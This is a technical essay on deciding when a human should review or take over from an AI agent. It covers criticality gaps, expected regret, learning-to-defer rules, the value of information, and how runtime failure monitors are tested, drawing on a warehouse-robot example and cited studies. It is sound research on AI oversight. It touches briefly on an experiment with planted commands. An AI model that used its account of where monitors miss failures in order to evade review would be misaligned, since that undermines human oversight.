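Suppose the warehouse robot has learned the wrong way up a new ramp. It always takes an action worth 10, although the other two are worth 90 and 20. A random action is worth 40 on average, so the true criticality is 10 − 40 = −30. This measure rates the moment as not critical because random behavior would be an improvement, even though a person who switched the robot to the best action would add 80 points.

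The researchers reply that the gap should still be wide at such moments. An agent usually makes a fatal choice because that choice worked in similar situations, and if the choice mattered there, the network will have learned a strong preference. They cite the low margins before losses in Beamrider as support. The reply is plausible for mistakes in situations that resemble familiar ones, but it gives no reason to expect a wide gap in new situations. Most losses in Beamrider also fell outside the top 5%.

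It also weakens the case for true criticality as the standard. On the new ramp, a wide gap would count as a false alarm, even though an overseer needs that flag. If a builder adjusted the gap to match true criticality perfectly, the flag would disappear. Grushin and colleagues include finding a better definition in their future work.

A builder can partly avoid the problem by testing specific alternatives. To explain an agent's behavior, Clifford and colleagues replaced its action at each step of a run with a different one and let the agent continue from there. In the runs that ranked highest by average spread, some of these alternatives reached the goal sooner in Acrobot or earned more reward in LunarLander. A test like this can find the agent's mistakes if it records gains as well as losses. On the new ramp, it would show a gain of 80 points for one alternative and 10 for the other.

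### Tests that disturb only the flagged steps

Most other tests of importance measures start from the moments the measures flag. The gap that Grushin and colleagues adapted comes from *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), where an attacker disturbs an agent's observations only when the agent strongly prefers its best action to its worst. If a few disturbances at those moments greatly reduce the agent's reward, the flagged moments are important.

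Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, used random actions instead of attacks. Their method trains a model to predict an agent's final reward from a whole episode, and the model's weights indicate how important each time step is. To test it, they take the top-ranked steps, find the longest unbroken run among them, replay the episode up to that point, and replace the agent's actions during the run with random ones. The agent then finishes the game. The score is

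$$\log\frac{\text{length of the run}}{\text{length of the episode}}-\log\frac{|\text{change in reward}|}{\text{largest possible change}}$$

and lower is better. A run that covers 5% of the episode and changes the reward by half the maximum scores log(0.1), or about −2.3. So does a run that covers 1% and changes it by a tenth. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, it also rewards a method for finding moments where random actions *help*, which true criticality would treat as unimportant.

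In a second test, Guo and colleagues used their method to pick the 30 most important time steps across 2,000 games of Pong, then forced random actions at those steps. The agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points for steps picked with four rival methods.

It is hard to tell whether such a drop is large without a random baseline. In *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) repeated the Pong test with their own detector, which needed only video and final scores. It learned to keep as few frames as possible while a second network could still predict the score from them. Taking random actions at the detector's top 30 steps cut the win rate by 78 points, or 86 if the detector had learned from several agents. Taking random actions at 30 randomly chosen steps cut it by about 55. If the two setups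 match as closely as Liu and colleagues intended, the four rival methods in the earlier study did worse than choosing steps at random.

The random baseline also showed that the new detector can do worse than random selection on agents it wasn't trained on. When Liu and colleagues trained it on one agent and tested it on others, its top 30 steps cut the win rate by 31 to 40 points, while random steps cut it by 50 to 63. Training it on several agents fixed this, increasing the drop to 77 to 85 points. A team that retrains its agent but keeps its old detector could have the same problem.

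A step can also predict the outcome when the agent's choice there doesn't matter. In Pong, a frame in which the ball has just passed the paddle predicts a lost point perfectly, but by then no action can prevent the loss. In a lost game, Guo and colleagues' method highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, tested an action-value gap directly against other methods. Their version was best minus average. They disturbed 10% of the steps in each game and recorded how many percentage points the agent's win rate fell:

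| Game | Action-value gap | EDGE | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 36 | 63 | 85 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (a simulated runner against a blocker) | 29 | 3 | 36 |
| Connect 4 | 23 | 33 | 35 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| StarCraft II | 72 | 70 | 83 |

The gap did worse than StateMask in every game, though it was close in several, and it beat EDGE in three of the five. Cheng and colleagues think value-based methods do worse because value functions tend to give neighboring states similar values, which makes the decisive state hard to identify.

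None of these attacks can reveal critical decisions that a method fails to flag. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 decisions are critical, and a method flags ten of them and nothing else. Random actions at those ten will cause a large drop in reward, so the method will look excellent even though the other ten were never tested. Grushin and colleagues made this objection in their two-page forerunner, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and it is why they also sample narrow gaps.

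StateMask includes a test that can detect misses, though only in total. Its network learns to randomize as many actions as possible without changing the agent's reward, so it randomizes the steps it considers unimportant. If it is right about them, the reward should stay the same. Across ten games, the reward changed by 5.2% on average and by 15% at most. An average change of 5% could mean that every episode goes slightly worse or that one in twenty ends in disaster. Cheng and colleagues also note that helpful and harmful effects in the same episode can cancel out.

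Human labels can also reveal misses, if people know which moments are critical. Liu and colleagues labeled the key moments in a simple grid world, such as picking up a key or opening a door, and their detector scored 80% on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. They note that nobody has such labels for more complex environments.

In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, people labeled whether a driving scene was dangerous rather than how much the choice of action mattered. A search for crashes that used these labels found runs with more unsafe driving than a search that used only the distance to the car ahead. In one scenario, the median share of unsafe moments rose from 21% to 32%. A search based on the action-value gap improved the results only slightly. This is weak evidence against using the gap to guide reviewers, because a scene can be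 dangerous even when no action would prevent a crash.

### A test protocol

A builder who plans to review a fixed share of decisions should start with *recall at a fixed budget*, the share of all critical decisions that fall within the flagged share. Suppose the warehouse robots make 10,000 decisions and people can review 5% of them, so the system flags the 500 with the widest gaps. The builder defines a critical decision as one where random actions cost at least 20 points and measures this in a simulator for a sample from each group:

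| | Decisions | Sampled | Critical in sample | Estimated total critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 200 | 4 | 190 |

The estimated recall is 200 ÷ 390, or 51%. Testing only the flagged decisions would have shown that 40% of them were critical, but it would have missed the other 190 critical decisions. The recall estimate depends on only four sampled misses, so from sampling error alone the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Most of the simulation time should therefore go to unflagged decisions.

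Random actions can't reveal the agent's own mistakes, so the builder should calculate recall separately for real failures. The test should also record the *lead time* for each failure, which is the time between the flag and the failure. If a person needs five seconds to understand the scene and the robot makes ten decisions a second, a flag fewer than 50 decisions ahead should count as a miss. The APE-X agent's warning in Beamrider came two steps before the loss, so it would count as a miss.

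Lead time also depends on whether it is measured from the start of the failure or from the operator's intervention. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a monitor that caught 8 of 11 failures on a stove task, with one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. Its median warning came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. But the failures typically began about two seconds before the operator intervened, so the monitor was detecting them roughly as they started. The operator was also already watching. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes the same limit in its own monitor, which detects failures as they occur and isn't designed to predict them.

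Earlier warnings usually mean more false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a score for unfamiliar observations with a score for uncertain actions. An alarm that requires both scores to be high still predicts 91% of failures. An alarm that requires only one high score comes sooner and catches more failures, but it also interrupts more successful runs. The test should therefore compare methods at the same number of alarms.

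Random flags are the simplest comparison, and they can do well under loose scoring. If a failure counts as predicted whenever a flag appears in the 100 steps before it, randomly flagging 5% of steps will predict 99.4% of failures, since the chance of no flag in 100 steps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The builder should score the random flags by the same rules as the gap and report the difference.

A second comparison should use only elapsed time. Failed robot attempts often run until a time limit, so an alarm that always goes off late will separate failures from successes without using any information about the robot's choices. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites a study called RESCUE, in which a simple counter got a perfect score of 1.000 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers controlled for how much of an attempt each method had seen, the score of a monitor that tracked the robot's progress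 fell from 0.979 to 0.637. A builder can guard against this problem by comparing successful and failed runs over the same opening period.

A learned signal can also end up mostly tracking elapsed time without anyone noticing. In *A Score Is Not a Policy*, Chadha (2026) trained a small reasoning system to decide when to replace its current subgoal. In one of three training runs, the position in the episode explained 97% of the variation in the learned score, and the system acted at the same point in 99% of episodes. The scores in the other two runs depended less on position, but none of the three systems beat the best fixed schedule with about the same number of replacements. Chadha picked that schedule using the same episodes as the comparison, which gave it an advantage. It would be fairer to choose both the fixed schedule and the gap threshold on one set of runs, then compare them on another.

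## Deciding whether a person's attention would help

Most of the tests in this protocol measure how much worse the outcome would be if the agent chose badly. A builder also needs to know how likely the agent is to choose badly and whether a person would do any better. Otherwise, the builder may send a person to a robot that needs no help, even when the gap has passed every test.

### Gap, regret, failure score and advantage

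The warehouse example shows the difference once we specify how often the robot takes the best action. Suppose it always does so on the open floor and in the slide, 99% of the time on the ramp, and only half the time at the glass door. Otherwise, it takes the second-best action.

The gap depends on the action values alone. Here it is the spread, best minus worst, written G(s).

*Expected regret* also takes the agent's habits into account. It is the value of the best action minus the average value of the actions the agent would in fact take:

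$$R(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

A mistake on the ramp loses 70 points but happens once in 100 decisions, so the expected regret is 0.7 points per decision. At the glass door, a mistake loses only 20 points but happens half the time, so the expected regret is 10.

The *failure score* is the estimated probability that the agent fails if it carries on alone:

$$F(s)=\Pr(\text{failure}\mid s,\ \text{agent continues})$$

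The *intervention advantage* is the expected outcome if someone steps in, minus the expected outcome if the agent continues, with the cost c of stepping in included:

$$A(s)=\mathbb{E}[\text{outcome}\mid s,\ \text{someone steps in}]-c-\mathbb{E}[\text{outcome}\mid s,\ \text{agent continues}]$$

Suppose a reviewer always picks the best of the robot's actions, and the robot then carries on as usual. The warehouse values the time spent on each review as highly as a 2-percentage-point increase in the chance of delivery.

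| State | Action values | Robot takes the best action | Gap | Expected regret | Failure score | Intervention advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 90, 89, 88 | 100% | 2 | 0 | 10% | −2 |
| Practiced ramp | 90, 20, 10 | 99% | 80 | 0.7 | 10.7% | −1.3 |
| Glass door | 80, 60, 30 | 50% | 50 | 10 | 30% | 8 |
| Already sliding | 6, 5, 4 | 100% | 2 | 0 | 94% | −2 |

Only the glass door is worth reviewing. Ranking by the action-value gap puts the ramp first, but 100 reviews there would save 70 points and use up 200. The slide has the highest failure score, but the reviewer there can only approve what the robot is already doing.

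Expected regret ranks the cases correctly here, but it is harder to estimate than the gap. The critic that picks the robot's actions can't also be used to find its own mistakes, so the 50% at the glass door has to come from another source, such as a second critic with independent errors or rollouts that show how often the robot's choice was best.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Real reviewers have an expected regret too. If the reviewer picks from the same list of actions as the robot, the value of the best action cancels out of the comparison:

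$$A(s)=R_{\text{agent}}(s)-R_{\text{reviewer}}(s)-c$$

Suppose the reviewer at the glass door picks the second-best action with probability e. The reviewer's expected regret is then 20e, and the advantage of review is 10 − 20e − 2, which reaches zero at e = 0.4. Review is therefore worthwhile if the reviewer is right more than 60% of the time.

A reviewer's mistakes matter much more on the ramp, where the wide action-value gap makes them as harmful as the robot's. Even if reviews cost nothing, they would help only if the reviewer erred less often than the robot, which errs once in 100 decisions. A reviewer who errs 5% of the time would lower the chance of delivery from 89.3% to 86.5%.

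Reviewers often just approve or reject what the agent proposes. Suppose the reviewer at the glass door rejects some of the robot's mistakes, never rejects a good move, and replaces each rejected move with the best one. The reviewer then has to catch at least 20% of the mistakes to make up for the 2 points deducted for each review. At the 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, each review would save an average of 1.4 points, less than the 2 deducted.

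A reviewer's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. If the accuracy of a reviewer at the glass door fell by the same 11 points, from 65% to 54%, the advantage would fall from 1 to −1.2, and a flag worth raising early in the morning would no longer be worth raising late in the morning.

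A branch of machine learning called *learning to defer* builds the helper's accuracy into the decision. In Mozannar and Sontag (2020), *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, a classifier can either label an example x itself or pass it to an expert. If every error costs the same and asking is free, the best rule is to defer when

$$\Pr(\text{expert is right}\mid x)\ \ge\ \max_y \Pr(y\mid x)$$

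The right-hand side is the classifier's chance of being right if it picks the most likely label. If asking the expert carries a fee, the expert's chance of being right must exceed the classifier's by at least that fee. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) generalizes this rule: a query is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee, whether the expert is a human or another model.

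Older work on classifiers that can decline to answer assumed a fixed penalty c for declining. The classifier then answers only if it is at least 1 − c confident. This is a threshold on the failure score, and it is the right rule if the helper is equally good everywhere. The robot's reviewer isn't, because none of the robot's actions can do much about the slide.

Mozannar and Sontag also warn against training the classifier first and comparing its confidence with the expert's afterward. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups. A simple classifier trained on both groups fits neither well. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well. For an agent with a regular reviewer, this suggests focusing training on the situations that the reviewer handles badly.

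Mou and colleagues extend the rule to an expert whose accuracy changes over time. Their system estimates the expert's current reliability from recent results, which are available only for the cases it deferred to the expert. It beat the standard method on image labeling, chest X-rays and hate-speech detection, but the experts were simulated.

### What a question is worth

Sometimes the person only answers a question, and the agent acts on the answer. Decision theory has a ceiling for what any answer can be worth, called the *value of perfect information*. It is the expected result of choosing after learning the truth, minus the expected result of choosing now:

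$$\mathrm{VPI}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a q_a\big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[q_a]$$

Here q_a is the true value of action a, which the agent doesn't know exactly.

Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, illustrates this with a company bidding for a contract. The company's own costs could be anything from $0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from $0 to $2 million. With its best bid, the company can expect a profit of about $281,000. Learning its own costs before bidding would add only about $10,000 to that, while learning the rival bid would add about $281,000. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain, but knowing it is 27 times as valuable because the company can do far more with the knowledge.

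Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998) applied the idea to action values in *Bayesian Q-learning*. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's value instead of a single estimate. Learning an action's true value helps only if it changes the agent's choice. This happens when an action that seemed inferior turns out to be better than the current favorite, or when the favorite turns out to be worse than the runner-up.

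Suppose the warehouse robot has to choose between two routes. One is worth 60 points for certain, and the other is equally likely to be worth 30 or 80. The second averages 55, so the robot takes the first. If a person could tell it the second route's actual value, it would switch half the time and gain 20 points, so the answer is worth up to 10 points, even though the estimated gap between the routes is only 5.

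By contrast, suppose the robot on the ramp knows that its best action is worth 90 and its worst is worth 10, but is unsure whether the middle one is worth 10 or 30. No answer could change its choice, so asking a person has no value, even though the gap between the best and worst actions is 80. The same is true of any gap the agent knows with certainty.

At the glass door, the value of a person's answer depends on why the robot errs. If the robot can't tell which of two actions is worth 80 and which is worth 60, it will value both at 70, and an answer would be worth 10 points, the same as the expected regret. With the third action at 30, the gap between the robot's best and second-best estimates would be zero in the one state where a question is worth asking. But if the robot knows the right action and a loose wheel makes it turn the wrong way half the time, an answer is worth nothing. The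 expected regret is still 10, and somebody has to take the controls or fix the wheel to reduce it.

The calculation relies on the agent's own beliefs. Dearden and colleagues note that the value of information is close to zero when the agent is confident in its estimates, even if that confidence is misplaced. The robot that had learned the wrong way up the new ramp would calculate almost no value in asking, although the answer would add 80 points. An agent can use this measure to decide when to ask about its doubts, but someone else has to look for mistakes it doesn't suspect.

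### Training on the results of help

Many systems for overseeing language-model agents call for help when a failure score passes a threshold. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse this performs than predicting the value of help directly.

Ordinary logs can't show whether another option would have worked better, because they record only what happened after the option the system chose. Zhang and colleagues replayed agents in ALFWorld, the simulated household, to a chosen point and checked that every step matched the original run. They then ran each available option from that point: letting the agent continue, handing over to a helper, or quitting. Success scored 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for the handover and for each further step. Regret is the best option's score minus the score of the option the system chose.

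The main experiment changed only what the system learned to predict. Every version used the same type of model, the same way of setting two thresholds, and the same 26 features of the run so far, such as the step number and the agent's stated confidence. The last version in the table predicted two numbers, so it needed a slightly different decision rule.

| What the system learned to predict | Average regret |
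|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail if it continued | 0.513 |
| The value of continuing | 0.451 |
| The value of handing over minus the value of continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether the helper would succeed | 0.124 |
| The value of handing over | 0.094 |
| The value of handing over and the value of continuing | 0.069 |

Deciding when to hand over based on the estimated value of doing so, instead of the risk of failure, cut regret by more than 80%. The averages cover 26 runs with 84 different test tasks, and each of the four versions that learned from the helper's results did better than the failure score in at least 24 of the runs. Regret also fell, from 0.295 to 0.098, in a second set of tests at points spread through each run.

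The difference between the two values, called the intervention advantage, did worse than the value of handing over alone, probably because the system can also quit. The difference is enough to decide what to do only when handing over and continuing are the only options. An advantage of 0.5 could mean that handing over is worth 0.8 and continuing 0.3, in which case the system should hand over, or that they are worth −0.3 and −0.8, in which case it should quit.

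A natural response to a poor failure score is to calibrate it. Zhang and colleagues calibrated the agent's stated confidence with Platt scaling, which passes every score through the same S-shaped curve. Average calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318.

Calibrating the failure scores with a rising curve can't help, because it keeps the states in the same order. Suppose a helper could rescue a state with a score of 0.75 but not one with a score of 0.85. If the system hands over in every state scoring above a threshold, any threshold that includes the first state also includes the second. The curve might change the scores to 0.4 and 0.6, but the second would still be higher, and applying the curve to the threshold as well would select the same states as before.

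Adding a second threshold, above which the system quits, doesn't generally separate recoverable states from hopeless ones, because the two are mixed together along the scale. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was the best option in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. Calibration is still useful for a team that can't move its threshold or that calculates expected costs from the probabilities.

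The helper in these experiments was the game's built-in planner, which played on until it solved the task or reached the 20-step limit. For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.4 as the helper on 300 new tasks:

| Rule | Handovers | Successes | Failures | Runs abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
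| Use the failure score | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| Use predicted values of each option | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% |

The system that predicted the value of each option handed over less often and succeeded more often. This test was less controlled than the first, because the two systems differed in more than what they had learned to predict. Zhang and colleagues also can't tell how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from quitting at better moments. On their scoring scale, where a failure subtracts as much as a success adds, the better system averaged 0.020 per task, while abandoning every task at the first decision would have averaged −0.010.

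The potential gain depends on the helper. On two sets of reasoning problems where the helper was the same model checking its own answer, regret fell only from 0.423 to 0.394 on school mathematics and from 0.436 to 0.417 on questions that combine several documents, and the second difference could be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the self-check in mathematics with a helper that was always right, the reduction in regret grew from 0.028 to 0.127.

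With a perfect helper, though, the true probability of failure is enough to decide whether to ask. A correct answer was worth 1, a wrong one −0.5, and asking subtracted 0.1. Asking was therefore always worth 0.9, while continuing with a failure probability p was worth (1 − p) − 0.5p = 1 − 1.5p, so the best rule is to ask whenever p exceeds 1/15. The larger improvement in mathematics must then have come from estimating and using that probability better. In principle, the failure score is insufficient only when the helper is better in some states than in others.

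No person took part in these experiments, which used a planner as the helper. A person needs time to understand the situation and may fail in states that the planner would solve. Weakening the helper changed the results. When the planner stopped after two steps, the system trained on the value of handing over did worse than the one trained on failure (0.316 against 0.232, where lower is better). Only the system that predicted both values did better than the one trained on failure (0.106). These figures come from only six runs.

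Using the method with people would also take a lot of their time. Running both the handover and the continuation took about twice as long as running only the continuation, and a person would have to play out every handover. That time might be reduced, because in a separate test the system kept 92% of the improvement with only a quarter of the extra outcomes, chosen where the predictions were most uncertain.

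### When stepping in does harm

An interruption can also ruin a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict whether an agent would fail. The model scored 0.94 at telling failing runs from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

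On a question-answering test, these interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38% or less. A second agent lost at least 2 points with every version of the intervention, and a third was at best unaffected. The second agent succeeded 57% of the time on its own and at most 54% with interventions at any threshold tried. Interrupting it equally often at random moments gave 49%, compared with 51% when the trained predictor chose the moments at its standard threshold. Most of the harm therefore came from the interruption itself. Nearly all of the harm occurred in the first two steps, when the agent abandoned a correct answer it was about to give.

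Vasudev and colleagues summarize the trade-off with three rates. The agent fails on a share p of tasks when left alone. Intervention rescues a share r of those failures and ruins a share d of what would have been successes. The success rate changes by

$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

so intervention helps only if

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time. Intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes. At those rates, intervention should help if the agent fails on more than 82% of tasks. The formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 12 − 0.11 × 56, or about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points.

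The pilot takes little effort, and a team could also run it with human reviewers, but it has limits. An agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only five or six of 50 tasks, so one pass through the pilot gives a very rough estimate of how many successes the intervention ruins. Some outcomes will also change by chance, because a language-model agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The three rates are averages over all tasks, so they can show that a trigger does more harm than good but not which flags to drop.

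Better prediction would not have changed much in these tests. If the system had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, the three agents would have gained 4 to 8 points. Letting each agent finish two attempts and picking the better one would have added 7 to 11 points, assuming perfect judgment. Where the agent can safely try twice, a reviewer may do more good by choosing between finished attempts than by interrupting one. This doesn't work for a robot on a ramp or an email that the agent has already sent.

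The interventions in this study gave the agent almost no new knowledge, since it had to find the better action itself. A person who supplies the right action should rescue more runs. The person may also ruin some runs, and we can't tell how many from the predictor's accuracy.

### What a small gap can rule out

The gap can't show that review is worthwhile, but it can show that it isn't. Suppose a reviewer replaces one action and the agent then carries on as usual. The reviewer's action is worth at most the highest value on the list, and the agent's own choice is worth at least the lowest. The most the reviewer can gain is therefore the expected regret, which can't exceed the spread:

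$$A(s)\ \le\ R(s)-c\ \le\ G(s)-c$$

If the spread is no larger than the cost of a review, the review can't produce a net benefit. In the warehouse, the builder can therefore rule out reviews for the open floor and the slide without knowing how often the robot errs or how good the reviewer is. These cases may make up most of the robot's decisions on most shifts. The builder can then limit the harder work of estimating regret to the ramp and the glass door.

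Only the spread gives this guarantee. The robot on the new ramp always takes the action worth 10 when another is worth 90, so its expected regret is 80. The gap between the best action and the average is 50, and the gap between the best and second best is 70, so both understate what a reviewer could gain.

The guarantee also requires that the gap not be underestimated. Random noise usually makes a narrow gap look wider, which only leads to unnecessary reviews. Errors that hide a gap, such as value flattening or a forgotten hazard, are dangerous. A builder can add a safety allowance to the estimate, like the 12 points in the earlier conformal example, but with a review cost of 2 points, the builder then couldn't skip any state, even one with an estimated gap of zero. If each review stopped a whole production line and the review cost were 20 points, the builder could skip states with an estimated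 gap below 8. The method is therefore most useful where the critic is accurate or the review cost is high.

Even an exact gap limits only what a person can gain by correcting one action. If the person takes over for k steps, the gains add up:

$$\text{gain}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t)\right]$$

The states s_t are the ones that the person's own actions lead to. In each state, the person's action can improve on the agent's usual behavior by at most the expected regret there. If a robot drifts toward the glass door over 200 decisions, the spread might be only 0.25 points at each one. No single review would be worth 2 points, but a person who steered through all 200 decisions could gain up to 50.

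The timing of help matters in such cases. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) presents a method that compares calling the expert now with waiting one more step, allowing for help that may come later. The method was tested on a small artificial problem in which one state carries a penalty and the agent's bad choices in three earlier states make reaching it more likely. A version that considered only the immediate reward called the expert in the penalized state itself, which was too late. The full method called in the earlier states. Its average reward was 8.0 while using the expert about half the time, compared with 5.6 for the immediate-reward version and 5.5 for the expert alone.

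The full method also did better on HIV treatment records, but the two versions were almost equal in a diabetes simulator, where treatments take effect quickly. All the experts were computed policies or standard treatments. An action-value gap already includes long-term effects, so using one would avoid the short-sighted version's mistake. But the gap doesn't compare getting help now with getting it later. If a person could correct the robot just as well two seconds from now, a wide gap is a weak reason to interrupt at once.

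A person who has information the critic lacks can exceed the bound with a single action. Suppose the robot can drive straight through a shutter or take a detour. Driving straight is worth 100 if the shutter is open and 0 if it is closed, and the detour is worth 50 either way. The shutter is open half the time, but the robot can't detect when, so an accurate critic estimates both actions at 50 and the gap is zero. A person who could see the shutter on a camera would choose correctly each time and average 75, a gain of 25. Mozannar and Sontag allow for experts with such information, and they describe the hard part as knowing when to defer without access to that information.

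The reviewer may also have options that the robot lacks. If a person can press a remote brake that raises the chance of delivery in the slide from 6% to 60%, stepping in is worth a net 52 points in a state that the gap had ruled out for review. The builder can repair the bound by adding the brake to the list of actions, which widens the spread in the slide from 2 to 56. Training the critic to estimate the brake's value then requires records of people using it.

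## Spending a limited number of questions while the agent learns

A correction to a finished agent improves one decision, but a correction made while the agent is still learning can also change what it does in similar situations later. The most dangerous state may therefore not be the best one to ask about.

Suppose a novice warehouse robot makes mistakes half the time at each of two places. At a loading dock it visits once a month, a mistake loses 40 points, so its expected regret is 20 per visit. At a junction it crosses 100 times a day, a mistake loses 2 points, so its expected regret is 1 per crossing. A reviewer who wanted only to protect today's deliveries would rather answer a question at the dock. But if one answer taught the robot the right turn for good, answering at the junction would save about 100 points a day. One answer rarely teaches that much, because each update moves the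 critic's estimate only part of the way. If the robot is training in a simulator, preventing a mistake at the dock is worth little.

### A teacher with a fixed number of hints

In *action advising*, a teacher tells a learning agent which action to take, but only a limited number of times. Torrey and Taylor computed the spread from a trained teacher's action values and tested several ways to use the limited advice. The student takes the suggested action, observes the result and updates its own action values as if it had chosen the action itself. The teacher has no access to the student's internal workings, so the two may use different learning methods and represent the game differently.

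The four methods differ in when the teacher speaks up:

- In *early advising*, the teacher gives a hint in every state until it has none left.
- In *importance advising*, it gives a hint only if the spread of its own action values reaches a threshold.
- In *mistake correcting*, the student also announces its next action, and the teacher gives a hint only if it would choose differently.
- In *predictive advising*, the teacher guesses the student's next action from its recent moves, so the student doesn't have to announce anything.

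In Pac-Man, the teacher could give 1,000 hints, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. Students without a teacher needed 400 to 800 games to learn. Torrey and Taylor compared the areas under the students' learning curves, which measure how much reward a student earns throughout training. When teacher and student were alike, importance advising did slightly better than early advising, and mistake correcting did better still. For students with the better description of the game, importance advising helped, but early advising was no better than no advice.

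Importance advising has a less certain advantage than mistake correcting. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pairing of teacher and student and reported the best one, whereas early advising has no threshold to tune. Even with this tuning, importance advising didn't significantly beat early advising in two of the six Pac-Man pairings. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and no single move wins or loses the task. The teacher had 100 hints, and choosing carefully when to give them brought only small gains.

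In a follow-up by Taylor (2014), a StarCraft student received just 50 hints in a fight between two units. Mistake correcting beat every other method, but importance advising was not significantly better than early advising. In Pac-Man, replacing the spread with the variance or the average absolute deviation made no significant difference, but raising the spread threshold from 100 to 250 left the student learning almost as slowly as one without a teacher. The teacher leaves hints unused if the threshold is too high and gives them all at the start if it is too low.

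These results agree with the earlier comparison of gap and regret. Knowing that a choice matters is useful, but less so than knowing that the student is about to get it wrong. A system that asks for approval already shows the reviewer the agent's intended action, but in other systems the teacher has to predict it. In most Pac-Man pairings the predictions were right about 80% of the time, and predictive advising usually beat importance advising. In Mountain Car the predictions were right only about half the time, and the advantage disappeared.

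The student's starting values also affect how much it gains from a hint. If they are too high, the estimate for the suggested action falls after the student tries it, and the untried actions then look better. The student tries each of those before it repeats the suggested one. Torrey and Taylor therefore started their students with low values.

### Sharing the job of noticing

Even with a limited number of hints, the teacher has to watch every state to decide when to give one. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured the teacher's attention separately from the number of hints in Pac-Man. In the paper's joint method, the student decides when to call the teacher, and the teacher then decides whether the state warrants a hint. After giving a hint, the teacher keeps watching until the student no longer needs one.

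They tried three rules for when the student should call. It could call when its own spread was above 50, because the choice seemed important. It could call when its spread was below 30, because it seemed unsure which action was best. Clouse had originally used the measure this way. Or it could call when the state was far from any it had visited. A small spread is a reason to stay silent under the first rule but a reason to call under the second, since a novice's small spread may reflect only its inexperience.

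When the student alone decided when to get a hint, the three rules showed no significant differences in performance. All three did worse than having a teacher watch constantly and correct important mistakes. After 200 games of training, the student with the constant teacher averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 for the next best method. But that teacher had to watch 72,382 states, while none of the student's rules required more than 6,359.

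With the joint method, when the student called in states with a wide gap and the teacher corrected only important mistakes, the student scored as well as it did under constant watching, and the teacher watched 11% fewer states (64,711). Calling at random half the time gave lower scores and took more of the teacher's attention. Calling when uncertain or in unfamiliar states did worse still, because the student rarely called in the states the teacher considered important.

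A novice's gap can work as a first filter if somebody better informed makes the final decision. The filter raised many false alarms, but the teacher could check each one quickly. It also improved with practice. The saving grew from about 7,700 states to about 92,000 when students had played 300 games alone instead of 100. But the joint method spread the hints over more games, so the teacher had to stay available for longer. This hardly matters for somebody who is sitting in the car anyway, but it is a serious drawback for an expert visiting a lab. The experiments also used a trained agent as the teacher, so they did not test the effect of lapses in attention.

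Asking for advice in unfamiliar states did relatively better when the student had first practiced in a version of the game without power pellets, the items that let Pac-Man eat the ghosts. That student's critic had learned to ignore the pellets, and without advice the student never learned to use them. Amir and colleagues also expect asking based on unfamiliarity or uncertainty to be more useful where the agent can undo most mistakes, such as when a robot maps new territory.

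### Whose critic supplies the gap

A novice's estimates of its action-value gaps are least reliable early on, when advice would help most. A trained teacher's estimates draw on long experience. But Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) point out in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the teacher's values are correct only if the student goes on to act as the teacher would, and a beginner usually doesn't after just one hint.

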